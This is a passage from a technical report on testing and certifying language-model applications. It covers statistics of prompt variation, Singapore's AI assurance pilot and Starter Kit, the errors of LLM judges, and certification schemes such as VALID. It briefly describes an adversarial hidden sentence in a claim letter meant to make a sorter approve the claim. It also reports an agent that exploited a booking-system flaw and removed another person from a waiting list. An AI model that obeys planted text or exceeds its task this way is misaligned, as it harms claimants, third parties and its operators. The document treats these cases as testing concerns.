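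The experiments affect a certificate differently depending on who controls the part of the context that varies. The provider controls the configuration and can hold it constant for a test, including the format of the instructions and the contents of the document store on a given date. If the claims sorter always uses the same template, sensitivity to format does not undermine the test, because the insurer can measure accuracy with that template and ignore the others. The result no longer applies once somebody edits the template or changes the model version.

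An insurer might want a certificate that survives such edits. It would then have to treat the instructions as a sample too. Messing's analysis shows why a larger test set cannot do this job. In simplified form, the variance of the measured accuracy is

Var = (variance between tasks) / N + (variance between prompts) / V

where N is the number of tasks and V the number of prompts tried. Testing more letters reduces the first term only. Suppose that accuracy differs between reasonable versions of the instructions with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A test of one version then leaves an uncertainty of about 4 points either way about the average over versions, even with a million letters.

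Everything the provider cannot hold constant belongs to the application domain, and the tester has to sample it. For the claims sorter, this means the letters, their attachments, and any earlier turns of a conversation. The retrieved passages also vary, because the search depends on the letter. If staff add documents every week, the sampling rule must also specify which state of the document store counts. The letters should be tested as claimants wrote them, because correcting the spelling would remove the errors that reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 the most.

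Conversations are harder to sample than letters, because archived conversations cannot simply be reused as a test set. A claimant's second message responds to the old system's first reply, and a new system might have asked a different question. Li and colleagues replayed recorded messages and acknowledge that this means the user cannot adapt to the new system's replies. A tester can instead use live participants or a simulated user, but a certificate based on simulation also depends on how closely the simulated user resembles real claimants. Laban and Hayashi found errors by the simulated user or the automatic scoring in fewer than 5 per cent of the conversations they inspected, but they still describe their conversations as idealised.

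The tester should also test at the temperature used in operation. Lowering it makes the results look steadier but may change what the test measures. *GYROval* cites a worked example with true-or-false answers in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

### Three claims about wording

Let Y(i, w) be 1 if the system handles task i correctly in wording w and 0 if it does not. A certificate could report any of three averages over the tasks:

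- with one fixed wording: the average of Y(i, w₀), where w₀ is the wording that the tester chose;
- on average over users' wordings: the average of Y(i, w), where w is a random wording from actual use;
- in the worst wording: the average of the lowest Y(i, w) over a stated set of wordings.

Suppose the insurer tests 200 claims, each described in five wordings. The sorter handles 168 claims correctly in all five wordings, 14 in four, 4 in only one, and 14 in none. It therefore gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, an average of 90 per cent. If a claim counts as correct only when the sorter gets all five wordings right, the score is 84 per cent. A test with one wording per claim could give anything from 84 to 93 per cent, depending on which wordings the tester picked. A provider who tried all five and reported the best result for each claim would get 93 per cent.

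A fixed-wording claim is reasonable for text that the provider controls but weak for text that users write. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), which studies when a small model is good enough for a narrow job, warns that deployers working close to the required threshold must certify reliability across several wordings because a result from one prompt is fragile. For the claims sorter, the average is the natural choice because it estimates the share of letters that the system will misjudge. The insurer can measure it without writing several versions of each letter, by drawing 1,000 different claims and using the one letter that each claimant sent.

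A worst-wording claim suits a use in which a single failure would do serious harm, or in which people will rephrase a question until they get the answer they want. But the result depends on how many wordings the tester tries. A sixth version could turn some of the 168 successes into failures, but not the reverse. The certificate must therefore state how many wordings the tester used and how the tester obtained them. The worst case can also be far below the average. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 measurement in which the older Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38 per cent with its worst prompt, 45 points below its best. A claim about every possible wording would require a mathematical bound, because no sample can support it. Random sampling is also not valid for users who try to cause failures, because they search for the wordings that fail.

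### Repeated wordings and repeated runs

The 1,000 answers in the example are not 1,000 independent observations. If the sorter understands a claim in one wording, it will probably understand it in the next, so the second answer adds little information. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the actual variance of a result divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. For groups of equal size it is

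design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per task and ρ is the within-task correlation. A correlation of 0 means two answers to the same task are no more alike than answers to different tasks, and 1 means they are always both right or both wrong. The insurer's figures give a correlation of about 0.8, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 238 independent ones.

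For an accuracy of 90 per cent, 1,000 independent answers would give a 95 per cent margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. The margin here is 3.8 points because the answers are not independent. Testing the 200 claims in one wording each would have given a margin of 4.2 points, so the additional 800 answers narrowed it only slightly. Even an unlimited number of wordings would raise the effective sample size only to 200 / 0.8 = 250.

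The error can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the requirement is an accuracy of 0.90 and the sorter gives 920 correct answers out of 1,000. If all the answers were independent, the binomial test that TÜV Austria uses for conventional models would give a probability of about 0.02, and the sorter would pass at the 0.05 level. With an effective sample size of 238, the same 92 per cent accuracy (219 correct) gives a probability of about 0.18, and the sorter fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that using the effective sample size in a binomial formula is only an approximation. A sounder method resamples whole tasks with all their answers, or uses a model that includes the correlation.

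A correlation of 0.8 between wordings is realistic, though it will differ between systems. In their human check, Hua and colleagues found agreement of 0.81 between the twelve wordings, on a scale close to this correlation. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than a quarter of the variance in commercial models' correctness, and about half in most open models, to changes in the prompt, which implies correlations of somewhat under 0.75 and about 0.5 respectively. With five wordings, a correlation of 0.5 would give a design effect of 3 and an effective sample of 333. When a system is more sensitive to wording, additional wordings are more informative, but users get less consistent answers.

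Running the same prompt several times adds little information about how a model will perform on new problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80 per cent of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, so treating all the runs as independent would give a margin of error for new problems about half as wide as it should be. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would give a correct margin only 14 per cent narrower than a single run would. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably be more useful at a higher setting.

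Repeating a prompt shows how consistently the system responds to it, but testers must then state whether they are counting prompts or replies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reported harmful output for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, so the published count does not show how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. That number matters because users receive one reply at a time.

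Different tasks can also be related if they share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examined arithmetic problems made by inserting new names and numbers into templates. The standard deviation of the score on a 100-problem test was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test had ten variants from each of ten templates. Similarly, if a few law firms wrote most of the letters in the insurer's sample from their own standard texts, the insurer would need letters from more firms, because more letters from the same firms would add little. Zhou and colleagues recommend a small pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the correlation, and using the rest of the budget for new problems.

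## Singapore's trials and guidelines for testing language-model applications

In February 2025 Singapore's IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a trial of outside testing for LLM applications. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed an application with 16 specialist testing firms. IMDA drew on the pilot for its Starter Kit of January 2026. In October 2026 the Foundation accredited its first five testing firms.

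### What the pilot tested

The organisers admitted only applications that were live or meant to go live. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model. According to AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, the applications included an airport's chatbot, a bank's tool for generating client emails and a fact-checking service for suspected scams. Of the 17 applications, 15 summarised text, 13 used document search and 10 held conversations. In 12 of them, the output went through a person before it had any effect.

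Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it. Fifteen tested for inaccuracy, which included incomplete answers and a lack of robustness. Nine tested for breaches of rules specific to their use, nine for harmful content and five for unfair bias. Many participants found choosing the risks harder than running the tests, partly because few of the jobs had been automated before and nobody had written down what a good result looked like.

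Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding suitable test data. Nine used data made for the application from old records or artificial examples, and ten simulated unusual situations. Seven used red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Only five used public benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as toxic content or insecure code. Public benchmarks don't cover details specific to one application, such as an insurer's own policy terms. For the fact-checking service CheckMate, the tester Advai began with several hundred public attack prompts and then added 386 written by people for this application. IMDA reports that the tailored tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

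Most testers used only a few hundred cases, and many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. IMDA and the Foundation did not ask for the results, so the pilot shows how firms test LLM applications but not how well the 17 applications performed.

### A hospital's report summaries

One of the clearest tests was at Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital. Its application reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on the tissue, lists the main findings, and recommends when the patient should return for another examination. The recommendation should follow an American guideline, which sets the timing according to findings such as the number and size of polyps. The hospital already scored the summaries automatically with a popular open-source tool, but did not know whether the score was reliable enough to replace a manual check of every case.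 A general score may give every statement in a summary equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe replaced the single score with several checks. The hospital's experts recorded the correct recommendation and eight key facts for each of about 100 anonymised old cases. The hospital then changed its prompt so that the application returned the eight facts in a fixed, machine-readable format. SoftServe's software compared each fact and the recommendation with the experts' versions. SoftServe also wrote the guideline as ordinary program code to check whether the recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted. Another check looked for contradictions, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a type of polyp) in a patient with no adenomas. The work took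 about 30 hours and needed no LLM judge.

The application sometimes made the right recommendation from wrong facts, which can happen when several findings lead to the same recommendation. Suppose a guideline sets a follow-up examination after three years for patients with either many polyps or one large polyp. If the application miscounts the polyps but identifies the large one, its recommendation is still correct. The same miscount in a patient without a large polyp could delay the next examination by years. The application would pass an end-to-end test on the first patient, but the check of the eight facts would reveal the error.

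Some of the faults were in the test itself. SoftServe's code had left out a few unusual cases, and the pilot did not include the planned check for contradictions in the experts' own answers. Because the format of an instruction can affect a model's answers, the results strictly apply only to the version with the changed prompt, which returned the facts in the fixed format. The hospital would have to use that version in operation or test the original separately.

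The sample was small for a medical use. The results are confidential, but if 95 of 100 recommendations had been correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true accuracy would run from about 89 to 98 per cent. The application might then be wrong for anywhere from one patient in fifty to one in nine. According to the case study, 100 documents cannot capture the variety of the reports, and 1,000 is a possible number for measuring accuracy in real use.

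### A money-laundering assistant tested on artificial data

The hospital had old records with answers that experts could check, but Tookitaki, which sells anti-money-laundering software to financial institutions, had no client data for its test. Its assistant, FinMate, writes a narrative about each suspicious case and answers investigators' questions. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) reports that the testing firm Resaro used artificial cases instead. Resaro knew the correct names, dates and amounts because they came from data it had prepared.

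Resaro tested 400 narratives. Of these, 200 were in English, chosen to cover small, medium and large cases, and 100 were in Mandarin. For the other 100, Resaro corrupted the input data with typing errors, nonsensical entries and impossible values such as negative ages. It also sent the chatbot 300 questions, including requests for forbidden things such as other customers' personal data. An LLM extracted the facts from each answer, and a program compared them with the known facts.

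The main measures were precision (the share of stated facts that are correct) and recall (the share of required facts that are stated correctly). If a case has ten required facts and the narrative states nine, of which eight are correct, its precision is 8/9, or 89 per cent, and its recall is 8/10, or 80 per cent. An investigator may notice a wrong amount when comparing the narrative with the file, but a missing fact is easier to overlook.

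Artificial cases with known facts make marking easier, but they are not a random sample of a bank's work. A quarter of Resaro's narratives came from damaged data. If only 1 per cent of a bank's real cases have such faults, an average over all 400 narratives would give the faulty cases far too much weight. TÜV Austria's example of blue and red metal parts has the same problem, which a tester can avoid by reporting each group separately. Making and checking the data also took labour. Resaro spent about 120 hours on the whole test and Tookitaki about 30, while the reported computing costs came to less than 300 Singapore dollars, partly because access to an LLM was free.

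### The Starter Kit and its five risks

The AI Verify Foundation drew four main lessons from the pilot: testers should choose tests that suit the application's use, expect to create test data, examine the steps inside an application as well as its output, and use LLM judges only with careful human checks. It also found that organisations underestimated how much time they would need from human experts. IMDA built these lessons and comments from more than 60 companies into the Starter Kit.

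The Starter Kit covers five risks. For the insurer's claims sorter they would be:

- **hallucination and inaccuracy**, such as an invented policy term;
- **bias in decision making**, such as sending more claims to an investigator when the claimant has a foreign name;
- **undesirable content**, such as an insult in a letter to a claimant;
- **data leakage**, such as another customer's bank details;
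- **vulnerability to adversarial prompts**, such as a hidden sentence in a letter that tells the sorter to approve the claim.

The version that IMDA released for consultation in 2025 did not cover bias. The insurer could test for bias by comparing results between groups, or by changing only the name in a letter and seeing whether the decision changes.

IMDA recommends testing the whole application's output first and then its components, even when the output looks good, because a correct answer can hide a fault, as it did at the hospital. This matters even more for agents, which are LLM applications that use other software to carry out tasks. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to book a gym class but found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only for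 a booking could have passed this agent. In a separate Starter Kit for agents, published in October 2026, IMDA tells testers to examine the tools, data and permissions that an agent used during its task.

Much of what testers look for in LLM applications also matters for conventional models. For *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues asked practitioners which properties they test or should test, and whether each applied to conventional models, LLMs or both. The researchers sorted the replies into 44 quality attributes. The practitioners said about 70 per cent of these needed testing in both kinds of model. Six attributes, or 14 per cent, seemed more relevant to conventional models, including interpretability and data distribution. Seven, or 16 per cent, seemed more relevant to LLMs, including confabulation, coherence and controllability.

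The survey had only 22 complete responses, and respondents mentioned most of the attributes just once or twice, so one person's opinion could decide which group an attribute fell into. Repeatability ended up among the attributes more relevant to conventional models, although LLMs are much less likely to give the same answer twice. The survey also covered what to test but not how, so it does not show that the same tests would suit both kinds of model.

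### Thresholds without a universal pass mark

The Starter Kit has no single pass mark for all applications, because a medical diagnosis tool must be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. IMDA asks each organisation to set its own thresholds before testing. For illegal content and serious subjects such as self-harm, it recommends allowing no failures in the benchmark test. In other cases, an organisation can compare the application with the people who did the job before, competing products, the underlying model or its own previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, requires 95 per cent of responses to be safe by default, but even one failure on the most serious subjects calls for an investigation.

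Under Singapore's voluntary Starter Kit, nobody has to check the thresholds a company chooses, whereas TÜV Austria's auditors check a developer's choice of measures. An insurer can therefore set a low threshold for its claims sorter and truthfully announce that the sorter met it. A buyer needs to know the threshold and the reasons for it to interpret that result.

IMDA also lets organisations revise a threshold after the test, provided they document the evidence for the change. For example, an organisation should tighten the requirement if an application meets its threshold with 99 per cent accuracy but the remaining 1 per cent of answers are dangerous. Lowering a threshold causes a statistical problem. Suppose the insurer requires 95 per cent accuracy and the sorter gets 188 of 200 letters right. The sorter fails, but it would pass if the threshold were 90 per cent. If the insurer lowers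 the threshold for that reason, the calculated 5 per cent risk of a false pass no longer holds, because the insurer chose the threshold to fit the result. The insurer needs a new sample to test the new requirement.

### How many prompts and how many runs

As a minimum, IMDA suggests 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It calls this good practice and says that there is no magic number. Such a test can find common faults, but it says little about uncommon ones. If a system fails independently on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in n random prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a perfect result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

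| Prompts tested, all without failure | True failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A rule of "no failures allowed" is therefore less strict than it sounds. A chatbot could handle all 200 test prompts about self-harm correctly and still fail on one in seventy such prompts in use. IMDA acknowledges that a system that meets a zero-failure threshold may still produce harmful content in unusual cases. The table's figures also depend on the prompts being a random sample of what users will write. If the testers wrote the prompts themselves, the figures apply only to the kind of prompt that testers tend to write.

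IMDA advises running tests several times and looking at the average, best and worst results, and at the variance and confidence intervals across runs. These figures show how consistent an application is on the same prompts, but not how well it will do on new ones. Suppose the insurer runs the same 100 letters through the sorter five times, and it gets 90, 91, 89, 90 and 90 right. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from these five scores is 90 per cent plus or minus 0.9 points. For new letters, the margin is more than 5 points either way if the correlation between runs is 0.74, the median that Zhou and colleagues found.

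IMDA recommends repeating the tests with the same benchmarks after a major change to the model, the instructions or the design. This is a good way to compare two versions, because a difference in scores cannot come from different questions. But to show that the new version meets its threshold, the insurer still needs letters that played no part in the changes. It could keep a fixed set for comparing versions and draw new letters for the final test.

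### Rare failures

In a footnote, IMDA states that detecting a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts for each risk category. The figure comes from a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI in AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot. It is too low by a factor of nine. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent prompts is

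P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this gives 1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 0.632, or about 63 per cent. The mistake may come from the fact that 10,000 prompts will contain one failure on average. An average of one still leaves a 37 per cent chance of none. For a 99.99 per cent chance of at least one failure, the tester needs

n = ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,100

Even 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 prompts. Mohiuddin used the original figure to argue that blind brute-force testing is impractical, and the correct figure strengthens the argument. An insurer that wanted the higher confidence level for each of the five risks would need about 460,000 prompts.

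Such rare failures can still matter. If the insurer receives 200,000 letters a year, a failure rate of 0.01 per cent means about 20 failures. Red teaming and simulation can find some of them with far fewer prompts, because the testers look where they expect trouble. But if a red team finds five failures in 1,000 attempts, that does not mean that 0.5 per cent of ordinary letters will cause one. The insurer still needs a random sample of letters to estimate how often failures occur.

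The calculation also holds only if the tester recognises each failure. No one is likely to read 92,100 answers, so an LLM judge would probably grade them. If the judge wrongly flagged 5 per cent of good answers, the nine or so real failures would be mixed in with about 4,600 false alarms.

### LLM judges and their errors

Thirteen or fourteen of the 17 pilot tests used an LLM judge; the text and a table in the AI Verify Foundation's report give different counts. The judge receives the question, the answer and a set of criteria, sometimes with a correct answer for comparison, and returns a grade. It costs much less than an expert and can recognise paraphrases that a simple word comparison would miss. IMDA warns that judges can be inconsistent between runs and may give longer answers higher grades. Leigh Bates of PwC writes in the pilot report that a judge may also be biased if it uses the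 same model as the application under test, or one from the same family, though PwC had not observed this in its own work.

The criteria can also be ambiguous. A "faithful" answer might be one that the source documents support, or one that they do not contradict. If the claims sorter tells a claimant that payment takes ten days and the policy does not mention a payment time, the answer is unfaithful in the first sense but faithful in the second. Two judges using different definitions could therefore report different error rates for the same answers without either making a mistake.

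Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low error rate. Suppose that 2 per cent of an application's answers are bad, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones. The reported error rate is then

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067, or 6.7 per cent

Out of 1,000 answers, the judge flags 67, of which only 18 are bad. An application that met a limit of 3 per cent would therefore appear to fail, with a rate of 6.7 per cent. A judge can also understate the rate. If it never flagged a good answer but missed half of the bad ones, it would report 1 per cent instead of 2.

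If the tester knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, the correction is simple:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests. But the result is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. A tester who believed that rate was 4 per cent would get a corrected rate of 3.1 per cent, while a belief that it was 6 per cent would give 0.8 per cent. A judge's average agreement with people is not enough for this correction, because it combines both kinds of mistake.

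IMDA recommends that experts check a sample of the judge's work. To turn such a sample into a corrected error rate, people should grade some of the answers that the judge passed as well as some that it flagged. Suppose that the judge grades 10,000 answers and flags 670. Experts read 200 of the flagged answers, chosen at random, and find that 54 are bad, which is 27 per cent. They also read 1,000 of the 9,330 unflagged answers and find two bad ones, or 0.2 per cent. The estimated number of bad answers is

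670 × 0.27 + 9,330 × 0.002 ≈ 181 + 19 = 200, or 2 per cent of 10,000

The margin of error is roughly half a percentage point. If the experts had graded 1,200 random answers without a judge, the margin would have been about 0.8 points. The judge therefore saves some expert work, even though its own figure was more than three times too high. If the tester had checked only the flagged answers, the estimate would have left out the roughly 19 bad answers that the judge missed.

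The corrected figure is only as reliable as the experts' grades. IMDA notes that people may disagree on subjective matters, such as whether a remark is offensive. A tester can have two experts grade some of the same answers to see how often they disagree. The correction may no longer apply if the judge changes, or if a change to the application leads to different kinds of mistakes.

### Accrediting testers instead of certifying products

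Several pilot participants asked for a scheme to accredit testing firms, so that customers could tell which were competent. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced one in May 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). By then the Sandbox that followed the pilot had brought the number of tested applications to 30. The Foundation launched the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 14 October 2026. The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, which are also listed among the pilot's testers.

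AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the conditions for accrediting testing firms. The Foundation checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, examines its track record, finances and capacity, and requires a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and covers only particular kinds of testing. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed this limit on scope at the launch.

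Accreditation does not certify any application. AI Verify Foundation states that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. It also states that a test covers only the agreed risks and does not cover later changes to the system. If Resaro tested the insurer's claims sorter, a customer would learn the results only if the insurer published them.

There are practical reasons to accredit testers before certifying products. An LLM application may change every few weeks, so a certificate for one fixed configuration would soon be out of date, while a testing firm's skills probably last for the year of its accreditation. A product certificate also needs an agreed threshold, which the Starter Kit deliberately leaves to each organisation. Finally, an accredited tester can adapt its methods to different settings, such as hospitals and banks.

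Two competent firms may still reach different conclusions about the same application, because they could choose different prompts, use different judges or accept different thresholds from their clients. Pilot participants wanted standards under which two testers would get the same result for the same system, which accreditation alone cannot ensure. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, Enterprise Singapore describes a proposed international standard for benchmarking and red teaming of generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. A common method would not settle how many errors are acceptable in a particular use.

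Some LLM applications are much closer to being certifiable than others. The hospital's summariser takes two kinds of medical report, extracts eight facts that experts can verify, and applies a written guideline. The hospital could specify which reports the application is for, draw a random sample of new ones, set a maximum error rate for each fact and for the recommendation, and keep the configuration fixed. An independent body could then certify that version much as TÜV Austria certifies a conventional model. The airport's chatbot would be far harder to certify because travellers can ask it anything. For such a system, a competent tester's report on specific risks may be the most a buyer can expect for now.

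## Three proposals for certifying language-model behaviour

Singapore accredits testing firms but does not certify the applications they test. Researchers have proposed several ways to certify applications, and three of them differ in what a certificate establishes. Under the first, a certificate records that an application behaved acceptably during a set of checks. Domain certification limits the probability that a system will write a given off-topic text. Conformal risk control limits the error rate among the answers a system gives without human help. The last two are mathematical guarantees that depend on certain conditions, so an independent body would still have to confirm that the software and data meet them.

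### A map of acceptable behaviours

Traditional software certification relies on tests whose correct outcomes are specified in advance. In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026) argue that this does not work for LLMs, because several outputs may be acceptable and the tester cannot predict which one will appear. Their scheme therefore describes a set of acceptable behaviours, with different checks for each.

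They distinguish three types of application by what happens to the LLM's output. In a standalone application, such as a chatbot, a person reads it. In an artifact-generating application, other software uses it, for example as program code. In a decision-making application, it determines what the application does next, as when the insurer's claims sorter chooses between "pay" and "investigate". The evidence can come from four stages: the LLM's original training, its adaptation to the task, its replies to prompts, and the effect of its output on the rest of the application.

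A certification authority arranges the checks in a hypergraph, a graph in which an arrow can connect groups of points instead of only one point to another. The authority can therefore require, for example, three checks to succeed before the next one begins. Each check specifies a part of the application and a way to collect evidence about it. A rule called a guard then selects the next arrow based on that evidence.

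One example from Bena and colleagues is an application that writes deployment files, which contain the settings for running a program on a cloud platform. The laboratory requests a file for a service that must stay available when a machine fails. If the LLM's file specifies several copies of the program, the laboratory checks whether traffic can reach them and whether the platform restarts them after a crash. If the file instead specifies a load balancer that adds and removes copies as demand changes, the laboratory checks whether it sets a minimum and a maximum number of copies. Similarly, a guard for the claims sorter could lead from "pay" to a check of the policy limit, and from "investigate" to a check that the stated reasons appear on the insurer's list of fraud signs.

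An accredited laboratory starts from every check that has no predecessor and follows the arrows as far as the evidence allows. It then removes the checks that failed or that it never reached. If at least one complete path to the final assessment remains, the authority issues a certificate containing the original hypergraph and the verified paths. In one example, a check of response time fails, but the application is still certified because another path is complete. A buyer therefore has to read the paths as well as the name of the property to see which checks the application passed.

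### The experiment on a cloud-security application

Bena and colleagues tried the scheme on an application that looks for security faults in cloud systems by running small programs called probes. The application has three LLM modules, one of each type. The first recommends which probes to run, the second explains their results to non-experts, and the third writes the probes' deployment files.

For the recommendations, the property was resilience to order bias. The LLM received the same list of 10 to 100 probes in two random orders and had to pick the 3 to 15 most relevant each time. The measure was

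bias = 1 − (number of probes in both answers) / (number requested)

Average bias ranged from 0.52 for Gemma 3 to 0.76 for DeepSeek-R1, so with DeepSeek-R1 only about a quarter of the recommended probes stayed the same when the order changed. Bias rose with the length of the list and fell with the number of probes requested. Chance alone would produce part of this pattern, because picking m of n probes at random gives an expected bias of 1 − m/n, which is 0.97 for 3 probes out of 100 but 0.40 for 15 out of 25. The protocol never repeats a run with the same order, so randomness in the replies may explain some of the measured bias.

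The explanation module failed. Its explanations had to be readable for a final-year high-school student according to two formulas. They passed the formula based on word and sentence length, but contained too many unfamiliar words to pass the other.

The deployment module had to write files that restricted a probe's privileges, its access to the file system and the user account it runs under. Bena and colleagues requested ten files with each of four prompts. Qwen3-Coder wrote secure files every time. The older Code Llama wrote four secure files with one prompt, one with another, and none with the remaining two. The scheme counted Code Llama's results on the first two prompts as passes, because its rule for this property required only one secure file.

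That rule makes sense if the application generates ten files, checks them all and uses one that passes. Without that check, the authority would be certifying a module that gets nine files out of ten wrong. The same rule would be far too lenient for the claims sorter. If the sorter had only a 50 per cent chance of judging each letter correctly, five independent runs would include at least one correct answer for 97 per cent of the letters.

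The scheme does not require a random sample of inputs or a statistical test, although an authority could write both into a check. The value of a certificate would therefore depend heavily on the authority. The authority must also list all the acceptable behaviours by hand, which Bena and colleagues acknowledge is a significant burden. If a supplier keeps its training process secret, the authority either leaves that stage out or relies on the supplier's documents. Bena and colleagues leave the rules for maintaining a certificate after the application changes to future work.

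### A limit on straying from the subject

A company that builds a chatbot for one subject usually does not want it to help with others. A health service's chatbot might refuse to help with tax fraud, but comply when the user adds a string of meaningless characters to the request. Tests can show that a safeguard withstands known attacks, but not that it will withstand new ones. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, therefore propose a limit on off-topic answers that holds for every possible prompt.

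Their method, VALID, uses a second and much smaller model, called the guide, which they train only on texts about the permitted subject. The guide does not receive the user's prompt. It receives the LLM's draft answer and calculates how probable that text is. VALID accepts a draft y if

log₂( L(y|x) / G(y) ) ≤ k × N

Here L(y|x) is the probability that the LLM writes y in reply to the prompt x, G(y) is the guide's probability for y, N is the number of tokens in y, and k is a limit the developer chooses. If the draft fails, the system generates another with the LLM. After T failed attempts, it refuses to answer.

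If k is 3, the LLM's probability may exceed the guide's by a factor of up to 2³ = 8 per token. Suppose the LLM gives each token of an answer about motor insurance a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives it 0.05. The factor is 2, so VALID accepts the answer. For an answer about tax fraud, the LLM might also give each token a probability of 0.1 but the guide only 0.01. The factor is then 10, so VALID rejects the answer.

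An attacker would normally look for a prompt that makes the LLM more likely to write the forbidden text. Against VALID this backfires, because it also raises the ratio. VALID can accept y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and it makes at most T attempts. The probability that the whole system M outputs y is therefore limited for every prompt:

M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

For a tax-fraud text of ten tokens and a single attempt, the limit is (8 × 0.01)^10, or about 1 in 93 billion. If a user tells the LLM to repeat that text word for word, L rises to almost 1 and VALID rejects the draft.

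The right-hand side of the formula does not contain L, so the limit would still hold if the supplier replaced the LLM, or if the insurer rewrote its instructions and added documents. The only condition is that VALID must receive the actual probabilities with which the LLM chose its tokens. A certificate based on test results would no longer be valid after such changes. A new LLM may still affect how often the system refuses and how good its answers are.

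However, the limit applies to each forbidden text separately, and there are countless ways to explain tax fraud. If a trillion texts each had a limit of 1 in 93 billion, the limits would add up to more than 1 and guarantee nothing about the subject as a whole. Emde and colleagues cannot list all forbidden texts, so they calculate the limit for each text in a finite collection. The highest of these limits, ε, is the domain certificate. For texts outside the collection, ε is only an estimate.

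For example, they suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a system that answers ten requests per second and may produce a forbidden answer once a year. This limit works for a single answer, but if the collection contained 1,000 answers with the same limit, the certificate would only guarantee fewer than about 320 forbidden answers a year.

### What the limit costs

In their medical experiment, Emde and colleagues combined Llama 3 8B with a guide of 184 million weights that they trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. They used answers to general-knowledge questions as the forbidden texts. With one attempt and an ε of 10⁻⁵, VALID rejected 15 per cent of proper medical answers. The score on the medical benchmark PubMedQA, counting only correct answers that VALID accepted, fell from 73.4 to 66.7 per cent. With an ε of 10⁻¹⁰, it fell to 47.7 per cent.

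A strong guarantee can greatly reduce the system's benchmark score. At ten requests per second, an ε of 10⁻⁵ would still allow a given forbidden answer about 3,000 times a year. The once-a-year level of 10⁻⁹ is much closer to the setting at which the system lost more than a third of its score. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the rate of wrong refusals at many settings, while raising the limit only fivefold. This would not work at a temperature near zero, because the LLM would keep producing the same draft.

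The company could use a small specialised model instead of the LLM, but the answers would be worse. In an artificial task with strings of characters, a small model trained only on the permitted task produced valid output in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with more than 90 per cent for the larger general model.

VALID does not check whether an accepted answer is correct. Emde and colleagues warn that the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. It could give "your policy covers theft" and "your policy does not cover theft" almost the same probability, because both are about motor insurance. The guide also lacks the context of the question. In their example, a tax chatbot could properly reply "Once a year" to a question about tax reports, so VALID might also accept that reply to a question about how often to shower.

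The insurer could use VALID to stop its application from writing poems or giving medical advice in letters to claimants, but this would not reduce the number of honest claimants whom the sorter wrongly flags. If the sorter can only output "pay" or "investigate", VALID would be useless because the sorter cannot stray from the subject.

### Calibrating a threshold for accepted answers

Conformal risk control does deal with correctness. The application scores how reliable each answer appears, accepts those that reach a threshold, and passes the rest to a person. The threshold comes from a calibration set, a sample of inputs with known right answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies when this procedure can succeed.

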